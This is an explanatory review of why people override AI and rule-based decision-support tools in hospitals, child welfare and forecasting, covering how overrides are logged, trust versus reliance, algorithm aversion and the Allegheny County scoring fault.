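# When users override AI decision-support tools: lost trust, workarounds and what override records show

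## What an override is and what gets recorded

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a score, a warning or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use these tools to flag dangerous drug combinations and patients who may be developing sepsis. Some judges see a risk score before they decide on bail, and some child-welfare workers see one before they decide which calls to investigate. Shop managers get suggested order quantities. Some tools use machine-learning models and others use fixed rules that experts wrote, but the two can look much the same to the user.

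An override is a decision that departs from a recommendation the tool has already shown. Overrides are very common in some settings. The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports published override rates of 46.2% to 96.2% for medication warnings. The same person may also follow a tool on one case and override it on a similar one. Override rates are usually based on clicks, so a high rate does not by itself prove that users have stopped trusting the tool, that the tool is bad, or that the users are careless.

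### From score to logged action

Take a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model produces a number, say 0.31, and produces a new one every time the patient's data change. A number on its own recommends nothing. Someone has to choose a threshold above which the software issues an alert, which Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, define as a message that software generates from a rule, an order, an entry in the record or a predictive model. (They keep alerts apart from the alarms of bedside monitors, which come from a device measuring the patient.)

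A lower threshold catches more cases but sets off more alerts, so hospitals balance the two. Many also add a silencing period, during which the software holds back repeated alerts. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* reports that a four-hour silencing period removed a substantial share of repeated alerts in its intensive-care data. Users may therefore never see much of a model's output and would have no chance to override it.

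*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists five ways to present an output that does get through: a pop-up that the user must acknowledge before continuing, a score on a dashboard, a worklist of high-risk patients, a link to a ready-made set of orders, and a message to a team. The choice also affects what gets logged. A pop-up requires a response, so the log records one, but for a dashboard score the log may show only that the software displayed it, not whether anyone read it.

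The standard record of the user's response contains little detail. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a specification for connecting decision-support services to health records, has the service send its advice as a "card". The user may accept a suggestion on the card, ignore the card, or dismiss it with or without a reason. The feedback to the service allows two outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden", along with the card's identifier, the time, the identifiers of any accepted suggestions and an optional reason. If the user ignores the card, the service receives no feedback, partly because the user may still act on the card later. The record has no outcome for "accepted with changes" and no field for what the user finally ordered or had meant to order before the card appeared. If a doctor prescribes the advised drug at half the dose, the response may be recorded as accepted, as overridden, or not at all.

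US rules require slightly more. Under *Decision support interventions* (2025), from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, certified record systems must be able to export the intervention, the action taken, any feedback from the user, the user's identity, the date and the location. This minimum does not include the model's score or the user's original plan. According to ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), the requirement covers "evidence-based" interventions, meaning rule-based alerts and warnings; predictive models are a separate category. The requirement may change, since ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule published in October 2026, removes or revises various certification criteria and has a section on decision support.

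A click can be only loosely tied to a decision. The clearest example is a trial that Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*. At 15 primary-care clinics, an alert advised doctors on patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It appeared when the doctor opened the chart and stayed until the doctor accepted it, deferred it or overrode it with a reason. It fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and deferred it 14.6% of the time by clicking "remind me next visit". Deferring required no reason, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some doctors used it as a workaround, a way to get their work done without using the tool as intended.

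Accepting the alert only moved pre-ticked orders into a shopping cart, where the doctor could sign, hold or cancel them. Doctors placed the recommended blood test from 28.2% of alerts and signed 32.5% of the tests they had placed, or about nine signed tests per hundred alerts. They signed 33% of the orders they had placed to start an ACE inhibitor (a common blood-pressure drug) and 12% of those to change its dose. Nobody signed a request for a kidney specialist's opinion. In four cases the doctor appears to have prescribed a drug by mistake, and the patient pointed it out. Counting every "accept" click as a success for the tool would include these mistakes and the orders that were never signed.

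The override clicks were no more reliable as a guide to what doctors did next. Some doctors who overrode the alert typed "done" or "already discussed", and one wrote about starting treatment at 5 mg and monitoring carefully. The most common reason, given for 22.7% of all alerts, was that the doctor would measure the blood pressure again, which postpones the decision and may well lead to the advised prescription. Orders in line with the advice were also more frequent among doctors who saw the alert (49.9%) than in usual care, where it ran without being shown (34.6%). So the alert seems to have changed doctors' prescribing even though they overrode it most of the time, with much of the change coming from orders they placed outside the alert.

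Logs can also undercount overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, studied drug warnings in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. The warnings appeared as text beside the order and needed no response. In earlier work, the group used only the log, counting an override whenever the doctor left the order unchanged, and found a rate of 61.9%. This time they read the patients' charts and found that many doctors had removed an order after a warning and then prescribed the same thing again. When they counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, the rate was 92.9%.

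Those two percentages are not directly comparable, because the later study picked warnings that doctors overrode especially often and the hospital had changed its drug database in the meantime. In the later study's sample, the log classed 200 alerts as overrides and 182 as acceptances, but reviewers counted 355 overrides in total. Even if all 200 logged overrides were real, at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances must also have been overrides.

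### Trust, reliance and the four combinations

Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the tool will help, while reliance is behaviour, the extent to which the tool's output changes what the user decides. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions that people make with AI advice, and they insist on the distinction because trust and reliance don't always match. People may have to use a system they distrust, or they may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

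Researchers measure trust with surveys and reliance by observing what people do, and the two measures do not always agree. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which paid online participants drilled for hidden oil on a map while a recommender of high, medium or low accuracy suggested where to click. The researchers measured reliance by the distance between the suggested cell and the chosen one, and confidence in the tool by an eight-question survey at the end. Reliance tracked the recommender's accuracy fairly well, but the survey answers tracked it less well. The game had low stakes and no expert participants, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a hospital. The result is still a reason to be careful about inferring users' attitudes from a log of their actions.

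Appropriate reliance means following outputs that are right and overriding those that are wrong. Users can therefore fail by following a wrong output or by overriding a right one. The table shows how many alerts Park and colleagues' reviewers put in each of the four combinations. The reviewers could not classify six of the 382 alerts.

| | User followed the output | User overrode the output |
|---|---|---|
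| **Output right** | Appropriate reliance (13) | Under-reliance (15) |
| **Output wrong** | Over-reliance (8) | Appropriate reliance (340) |

Over-reliance includes automation bias, which is following a tool's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. An override rate counts justified and unjustified overrides together. In Seoul, reviewers judged 340 of the 355 overrides justified and 15 unjustified. If those two numbers were swapped, the override rate would be the same, but nearly all the overrides would be unjustified, which would be a serious problem.

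Filling in the rows is hard because someone has to establish what the right output would have been. Park and colleagues' three reviewers reached only moderate agreement on whether an alert was relevant to the patient. For risk scores, the difficulty is partly one of principle, because a warning of a 30% risk isn't necessarily wrong if the patient stays well. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, note that large language models now give advice in many situations with no ground truth to check it against.

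The left-hand column has a problem of its own. It mixes people whom the tool persuaded with people who would have made the same decision without it. A radiologist may agree with a tool on 95 scans out of 100 and never once have changed her mind because of it. Raees and Papangelis therefore separate the agreement fraction, which is how often decisions match the advice, from the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first decision after seeing it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the point into a formal definition:

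γ = Pr[ *a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ ]

Here *a* is the final decision, *y*ᴬᴵ is the tool's recommendation and *y*ᴴ is what the person would have decided alone. The reliance level γ is the probability that the person follows the tool when *y*ᴬᴵ and *y*ᴴ differ. When they match, reliance is undefined, because the final decision would be the same whether or not the advice had any effect.

### The denominator of an override rate

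An override rate is the share of shown outputs that users did not follow, and the same behaviour can give different rates depending on which outputs are counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool gives advice on 1,000 cases, 200 times as a pop-up and 800 times as a line of text. Users depart from the advice 100 times, including 60 times after a pop-up. The override rate is 10% over all shown outputs and 30% over pop-ups alone. Suppose also that users had planned something other than the advice in 150 cases, kept to their plan in 100 of them and gave way in 50. Over those disagreements the override rate is 67%, and γ, the share in which users gave way, is one third.

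Recording methods also differ in how they treat outputs that nobody reads. Park and colleagues' method counts an override if a doctor in Seoul never noticed a line of warning text and the order stood. Under the HL7 specification, a card that a user ignores generates no feedback, so it is excluded from any rate the service computes from its feedback records.

Disagreements are the most informative denominator, but they are the hardest to count because they require a record of what the user had in mind before seeing the advice. Experimenters get this record by having people decide first, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses these first decisions to count acceptance where they exist, and otherwise estimates it from the decisions of people who received no advice. At work, few people write down a provisional answer before the software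 gives its own. Drug warnings are a partial exception, since the order that triggers the warning records what the doctor intended. When an alert fires as the chart opens, there is no such record, and the doctor may not have had a plan yet. One doctor in the kidney trial wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early."

A pooled override rate gives most weight to the people who see the most alerts. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts. Forty of the 584 prescribers received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of theirs. The other 544 averaged 70%, so the pooled rate overstates how often the typical prescriber overrode alerts.

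Override rates also vary with the mix of staff and patients. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in an emergency department, where residents overrode 64.2% and senior faculty 55.9%. The rate was 57.1% for the most severely ill patients and 68.6% for the least ill. A department's override rate could therefore rise after a change in the rota even if every doctor behaved as before.

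### Three explanations for the same number

Users may override a tool because they have lost trust in it after past failures and now discount its recommendations. They may also be using sound judgement, because they have information the tool lacks or can see that its output is wrong for this case. Workload and incentives can also lead to overrides, as when an alert comes at a bad moment, follows dozens of others that day, or calls for something that would take the user's time or money.

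An override rate of 60% could have several causes. Users who have given up on a tool might dismiss six alerts in ten largely regardless of content. Users who check every alert would dismiss the same number if six in ten were wrong. Users who read alerts on quiet days and click through them on busy ones could also reach that rate. The comments in the kidney trial show how a single rate can count overrides with different motives equally. One doctor overrode an alert with the comment "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the patient had once had a dangerous swelling reaction to the type of drug the alert proposed. Another demanded, in capitals, the removal of an alert that got in the way of starting a visit.

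The explanations predict different patterns of overrides. If users are exercising judgement, overrides should cluster on wrong outputs. If users have lost trust, overrides should rise after a visible failure, even on outputs that are right. If workload is the cause, overrides should rise when the queue is long. Testing these predictions requires data on the order of events, the user's circumstances and whether each output was right, none of which can be recovered from a single override percentage.

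## The view that overrides show lost trust

On this view, people override a tool because they have seen it fail. Suppose a nurse answers three sepsis alerts and finds all three patients well. She discounts the fourth alert, and if that patient is ill, she has overridden a correct alert.

The idea comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the early research was on operators of automated plants. *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) summarises the main theories. Muir held that trust in a machine is based on its predictability, its technical competence and the operator's expectations of it. Lee and Moray held that it is based on the machine's performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). In both accounts, trust depends heavily on what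 the operator has seen the machine do.

Lee and Moray later found that operators in a simulated plant tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability to run the plant by hand. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse" and named false alarms as a common cause. In a 2004 review, Lee and See described trust as guiding reliance without fully determining it.

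Because users compare their trust in the tool with their confidence in their own judgment, overrides can increase when trust falls or when self-confidence rises. A junior doctor who gains experience may override a tool more often without trusting it any less.

### A simple updating rule

Pelta, Verdegay and colleagues (2020), in *Trust dynamics and user attitudes on recommendation errors*, model trust as a number *T* between 0 and 1 that changes after every recommendation:

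after a good recommendation, *T* becomes *T* + *g*

after a bad recommendation, *T* becomes *T* − *d*

If the drop *d* is larger than the gain *g*, a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. Lee and Moray's comparison can be added as a rule that the user follows the tool when her trust *T* is above her self-confidence *c* and otherwise keeps to her own plan. The table shows eight cases in which her plan differs from the tool's advice, using invented values of *g* = 0.05, *d* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.62.

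| Case | Trust before | Tool's output | User's decision | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | Right | Follows | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Right | Follows | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | Wrong | Follows | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.70 | Right | Follows | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | Wrong | Follows | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.65 | Wrong | Follows | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.55 | Right | Overrides | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.60 | Right | Overrides | 0.65 |

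In both overrides, the user rejected a correct output. The order of the failures also affects trust. If the three wrong outputs come at cases 3, 5 and 8 instead, trust never drops below 0.65 and the user overrides nothing. So two people who see the same tool fail equally often can still treat it differently, which is one possible source of inconsistent overrides.

The rule also implies a minimum accuracy for trust to grow. If the tool is right with probability *p*, trust changes on average by *pg* − (1 − *p*)*d* per case, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*g* + *d*). If the drop is twice the size of the gain, the tool must be right more than two-thirds of the time. Many alerts about rare conditions are right far less often than that. A user who followed this rule would lose trust in those alerts even if they caught patients whom the staff would have missed.

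Pelta and colleagues simulated the rule with 100 users, who received advice on whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. Each user followed the advice with a probability equal to their trust. When the drop in trust was up to 1.46 times the gain, every run ended with all users following all the advice. When it was 1.7 times the gain or more, no run reached that point within 5,000 rounds. At twice the gain, average trust almost always stayed below 0.3, so users rejected about seven recommendations in ten. A fairly small difference in how heavily users weighed errors therefore changed the outcome from full acceptance to widespread rejection. However, the simulation used no human data, and the quality of the advice depended on how many users followed it.

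Human data suggest that people differ in this weighting. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, participants chose between investment funds run by human managers and funds run by algorithms. Those who expected less of the algorithms gave more weight to the algorithms' errors. About as many participants leaned towards algorithms as leaned away from them, so a single value of *d* would describe few of them well.

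The rule simplifies real work in at least two ways. It gives the user a single level of trust in the whole tool, although she may distrust only the kind of output that failed, or may come to distrust other tools too. It also assumes that she finds out whether the tool was right even when she overrode it. In the table, her trust recovers after case 6 only because she learns that the next two outputs were right. A doctor who dismisses a warning may never find out whether it was correct, so her distrust could last long after the tool has improved.

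### False alarms and misses

A warning tool can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by staying silent when something is (a miss). False alarms make people slower or less likely to act on the next warning. Misses make people stop relying on the tool's silence and go back to checking the underlying data themselves. Following Meyer, researchers in this area call acting on a warning "compliance" and relying on silence "reliance", which is narrower than the general sense of the word.

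Since a lower threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms, it should make users comply less and rely more. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common the danger is. The alarm that Wiczorek and Manzey simulated caught 80% of faulty containers in a chemical plant but also went off for 40% of those without faults. About 89% of this same alarm's warnings are true when 80% of the containers are faulty, but fewer than 10% are true when 5% are faulty.

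Override records capture only part of the loss of trust. When users stop complying with a tool's warnings, they dismiss them, and those dismissals can be counted in a log. But users who no longer trust the tool's silence to mean that all is well order extra tests or keep watching the monitor, which isn't recorded as an override because there is no output to override. A tool that misses problems could therefore lose its users' trust with no change in its override rate.

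Dixon, Wickens and their colleagues studied both responses with dual-task experiments, in which people monitor an alerting system while doing something else. People who rely on the system's silence should have more attention for the other task. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots hold a cursor on a target with a joystick, a stand-in for flying the plane. In the corner of the screen, a traffic display warned of aircraft on course to come too close. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, 80 in each 14-minute session, and the alert was right about 75% of the time. Twelve pilots used a version that gave ten misses and ten false alarms, and twelve others used one with a lower alert threshold, which gave four misses and 16 false alarms.

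When the alert missed fewer conflicts, the pilots' tracking error fell by about 11%, from 273.7 to 244.7, as expected if they relied more on the alert's silence. The evidence that false alarms slowed them was weaker. Response times averaged around nine seconds and did not differ overall between the two groups. Pilots with the alarm-prone version were about a second slower only in some conditions, such as when the joystick task was easy. They were also much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, which Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain.

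The experiments were small and used different pilots in each group. According to the paper's results section, reliance on the standard two-level alert rose with the lower threshold, but according to its discussion, reliance fell. Wickens and Colcombe also describe conflicting results from related studies: Dixon and Wickens (2006) found that misses harmed the second task, but Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) did not. About 70% of the alerts in the alarm-prone version were true, and Wickens and Colcombe caution that false alarms could have a much larger effect where most alerts are false. Mostly false alerts are common in hospitals, where the effect would also be hard to separate from alert fatigue, which depends partly on the number of warnings.

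### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people abandon a tool after seeing it err. The title phrase means preferring human forecasts to an algorithm's better ones. In the paper's first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted from application data how well past business students had done. Some began with 15 practice cases that showed them a statistical model's performance, their own, or both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more cases, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

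In all four studies that varied what people saw, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the human forecasters. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the student task and 90–97% more on a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model outperform the human, and they were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

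Confidence ratings fit the lost-trust view well. In the first study, participants rated their confidence in the model at about 3.1 out of 5 if they had not seen it perform and about 2.6 if they had. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. The drop in confidence in the model statistically accounted for part of the change in their choices.

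Self-confidence also mattered. People who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster mostly chose the human. In the second study, some participants had an easier target, earning money for any forecast within 20 percentiles. They were more confident in their own forecasts than other participants were (3.20 against 2.67). They chose the model less often even though their confidence in it was about the same, so people can decide against using a tool without thinking less of it.

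The effect varied in strength. In the first airline study, the difference was not significant among people who had seen the model beat them (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues then repeated that study with 1,036 people because some earlier, similar studies had given weaker results. The effect appeared again, but it was sometimes modest. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

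Some loss of confidence was also reasonable. Participants in the control group of the larger study expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed six. Seeing the model perform corrected an inflated expectation, and the mistake was to turn to a worse forecaster. These choices also weren't overrides in the strict sense. Participants made one decision for the whole paid round before seeing any of the model's forecasts in it, whereas a doctor can accept or reject each recommendation separately.

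Later results on algorithm aversion are mixed, partly because researchers define the term differently. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some require the algorithm to be recognisably the better option, while others count any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. Few of the later experiments show people an algorithm's errors and then measure whether they use it.

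*Adapting to the algorithm* describes a study in which participants could ask an algorithm for help. For 73 of them, the researchers plotted how often the algorithm erred on easy items in the first 20 trials against how often the participant later asked for help on hard items. If early errors put people off, participants who saw more of them should have asked for help less often, but the fitted lines were horizontal. The researchers did not randomly vary the number of early errors, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it counts against the idea that early mistakes always drive users away.

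Other experiments compare responses to human and algorithmic advice when participants have not seen either fail. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions, varied what they knew about the source, and found no aversion to the algorithm. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person but agreed with it just as often, so an override log would show no difference. But in an older experiment described in *Blame the Machine?*, 130 business students discounted a stock-price forecast much more steeply when it was labelled as an algorithm's. If people discount advice from an algorithm they have never seen fail, some of their overrides are due to low initial trust rather than lost trust.

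A high rate of rejected advice does not by itself show that users have lost trust. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 45.1% of participants from the general public and 44.4% from the US Military Academy failed to follow an algorithm's advice when it was correct. The researchers coded this as algorithm aversion, but acknowledged that they could not separate distrust of the algorithm from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

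### Letting users adjust the output

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were much more willing to use a model when they could change its output slightly. Participants forecast students' percentiles on a mathematics test and could choose to use a model that, they learned, was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose it when they had to take its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles. This suggests that doubt about a tool's accuracy is not the only reason people avoid it, since permission to make small changes should otherwise make little difference.

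The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a later study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not alter its forecasts, 71% when they could move them by up to ten or up to five percentiles, and 68% when they could move them by up to two. A two-percentile adjustment can do little for a forecast that is off by 17.5 percentiles. People seem to want some control, and may reject a tool whose accuracy they accept if they have none.

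Participants in those studies knew the model's average error but had not yet seen it make errors. A fourth study, with 818 participants, tested lost trust more directly. For ten cases, some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. All of them then learned how far off their forecasts had been. Satisfaction and confidence in the forecasting process fell significantly only among those who had been unable to adjust the forecasts. For the next ten cases, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to.

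Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) replicated the main finding in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, a preregistered study with 280 participants who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Of those who could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not change its predictions. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference to their choice (63.9% against 60.2%), although the study was too small to detect a minor effect.

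Adjustment does not always improve decisions. In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2016 studies, forecasts became more accurate mainly because more people used the model. In one study, people who could change ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount did no better than people who could change none. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) let one group of users alter the separate components of a sales forecast, such as the trend and the weekly cycle, and this group made the most harmful adjustments.

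Adjustable outputs also make override records harder to interpret. The people who could move forecasts by up to ten percentiles moved them by 4.7 on average. A log that counts any departure from the recommendation as an override would include many of those small changes, even though many of the same people would have ignored the model entirely if they couldn't adjust it. Letting users adjust the output can therefore raise both reliance and the override rate.

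### Errors by language models

Experiments with large language models suggest that an error lowers trust mainly among people who notice it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants judged a model's answers along with its step-by-step reasoning, into which the researchers had put mistakes. People who spotted the mistake reported much lower trust, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as when the reasoning was sound. The researchers did not assign who would notice the mistakes, so the link may run partly the other way, with people who already doubted the model reading more carefully. Wickens and Colcombe mention a similar pattern in older automation, where people's dependence on a system varies with how obvious its errors are.

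Not everyone who knows that language models make things up trusts them less. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative survey, found that 49% of participants reported no change in their trust, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of the last group had not known about the problem and probably lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. Participants also said their trust varied with the task, and one would never trust ChatGPT on important questions outside their own knowledge. The survey measured self-reported attitudes and did not check whether participants overrode more answers afterwards.

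Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so a user may suspect that a model is unreliable without knowing which answer is wrong. There is little evidence on how people react. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), five participants saw repeated answers to a question about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The responses varied in structure and emphasis but gave the same main answer, and some participants said their trust had not fallen. One took the agreement between ten responses as a sign that the model had a reliable source. That inference is risky because a model can repeat the same mistake.

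When a tool contradicts itself on a point of fact, users may check its answers more closely and keep using it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a participant who asked ChatGPT whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and then to 2006. The participant noticed the contradiction, spent three more rounds checking individual facts, and reached the right answer. This is a single case, but the simple updating rule does not allow for it.

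### Changed behaviour without a change in trust

The account so far assumes that failures change behaviour by lowering trust. Wiczorek and Manzey tested that assumption with their simulated chemical plant. Their 56 participants filled orders for chemicals while an alarm flagged containers that might be faulty. They were split into five groups, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Participants first worked through 100 containers with feedback to learn how reliable the alarm was. They then estimated its reliability and rated their trust in it. After that, they worked for points without feedback on each alarm.

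Participants responded more often when they believed the alarms were more reliable (a correlation of 0.65). Trust was more weakly correlated with how often they responded (0.35), and the analysis found no sign that perceived reliability affected responses through trust. Participants seem to have acted directly on their estimate of how often the alarm was right. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that ignoring an unreliable alarm can be a sensible way to free up time for other work.

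A correct response to a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so repairing a flagged container was the better choice only if more than half of the alarms were true. Participants with the 70% and 90% alarms responded to over nine alarms in ten, which was sensible under this scoring. With the less reliable alarms, they responded at a rate close to the share of alarms they believed to be true. This was a poor use of those beliefs, because with a 30% alarm, ignoring every alarm earns an average of 0.8 points per alarm, while responding to a random 30% of them earns about 0.3.

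Oddly, the trust ratings were lowest for the alarm that was right half the time and somewhat higher for alarms that were nearly always wrong. Wiczorek and Manzey think that participants were rating how predictable the alarm was, in which case the scale may have missed the kind of trust that the older theories describe. Each group also had only ten to twelve people, too few to rule out a modest role for trust, and other studies have found a closer link between trust and responses. The experiment still shows that people who have seen a tool fail may ignore more of its warnings without reporting a matching loss of trust. But participants had no way to check whether a particular alarm was true, whereas a doctor who doubts an alert can usually open the chart or examine the patient.

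## The view that overrides are sound judgement

A user may override a tool because she has information about the case that the tool lacks, even if her opinion of the tool hasn't changed. A doctor can think highly of a drug-warning system and still dismiss its warning about two drugs that a patient has taken together for years without trouble.

*You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a paper on film recommendations, takes this argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that much economic knowledge is scattered among individuals who know their own circumstances, and that no central authority can collect it all. A recommender system is central in this sense because it pools the recorded behaviour of many people, but it has no information about a friend's enthusiasm for a film unless someone reports it.

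### The private-information account

Here, *x* is the information that the model uses, and *z* is the extra information that only the user has. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of *z* from emergency medicine. Doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score to judge how dangerous a case of bleeding in the gut is. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score has no input for them. The patient's record may not mention them, but the doctor can ask the patient.

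Let *a* be the tool's recommendation and *b* the user's alternative. Overriding is right when

Pr[ *b* is correct | *x*, *z* ] > Pr[ *a* is correct | *x*, *z* ]

The model knows only *x*, so it can be accurate on average and still recommend the wrong thing for this patient without any malfunction.

When there are only two options, Bayes' rule gives how strong the evidence for an override must be. If the tool is right in 80% of cases with this *x*, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. The user should then override only if *z* is more than four times as likely to turn up when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. If the tool is right in 95% of these cases, *z* must be more than 19 times as likely. So fewer facts justify overriding a more accurate tool. This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If leaving a child in danger is much worse than a needless visit, weaker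 evidence is enough to override a low risk score.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people catch a tool's errors when making real decisions. Since August 2016, workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) covers the tool's first 17 months of use.

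One of the tool's two models estimates the probability that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and the other estimates the probability of another call about the same child. The software converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score across both models and all the children in the call. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the call also gets a "mandatory screen-in" label, but a worker can still turn the call away if a supervisor approves.

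The fault lay in the database queries that fetched the models' inputs during a call. Some wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history of contact with the authorities could look as if it had none. Other scores were off because information about the adults in the case changed after the call. The researchers recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their sample was 11,802 calls in which the worker saw a score and was free to decide. It excluded calls that the law requires the county to investigate, such as those alleging sexual abuse.

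Workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with an underestimated score for investigation, compared with around 30% of the rest. The two rates would have been the same if workers had followed only the displayed score. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, the investigation rate hardly varied with the displayed score, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

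They were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated overestimated calls less often than others only in the top band of displayed scores. Of all calls with the mandatory label, they sent 66% for investigation, compared with 57% of those labelled by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges did the reverse. The judges discounted recommendations that were too high but, for violent offences, tended to follow ones that were too low. People may be quicker to correct the kind of error they fear more.

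The results of the investigations supported the workers' choices. In the 11–15 band, the county opened a case after more than half of the investigations that followed an underestimated score, but after only 15% of the others.

One reason to be careful with these results is that workers could open the county's records, which held the correct history, and many had learned the job before the score was introduced. Much of their *z* was therefore information that the model should have had in its *x*. Making up for corrupted inputs is useful, but it is easier than improving on a model that works properly.

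The other is that a worker who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, since she would have judged each call on its merits. But the workers as a group did respond to the tool. After its launch, the investigation rate for calls that qualified for the mandatory label on the recalculated score rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%. The data cannot show whether the workers who caught the errors were the ones who normally paid attention to the score.

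### A second analysis of the same calls

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova returned to the data in a longer working paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Its sample of 12,680 calls from before the launch and 10,946 from after it differs from the earlier paper's, and so do the investigation rates. Workers investigated 63% of calls before the launch and 57% after it.

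By the paper's count, only 22% of calls had exactly the right score on the screen. The score was too low for 53% of calls and too high for 24%, although most errors were small. More than two-thirds of the calls that should have had the mandatory label lacked it. Workers still investigated these unlabelled calls about as often as the labelled ones. Fogliato and colleagues call this surprising, and point out that most of these calls still had fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool may have made workers more attentive to a family's history in general.

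This time the researchers used a regression to compare calls with the same recalculated score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it was correct. This is surprising, because a low score should discourage workers from investigating if it has any effect. The likely reason is that the errors were not random. The researchers could partly predict their size from other features of the case, and the families with underestimated scores seem to have been at higher risk than even their recalculated scores implied. Once the county investigated, the odds that it offered services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high for these families as for comparable ones.

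The design can therefore rule out blind obedience, since workers who obeyed the displayed score would have investigated fewer of these calls. It cannot measure how much the wrong scores influenced them, because they might have investigated even more of these families if the scores had been right. A comparison with how workers treated the same kinds of call before the launch would have helped, but neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they could not work out which earlier calls it would have affected. The county also learned what a family needed only if it investigated, a problem known as selective labels.

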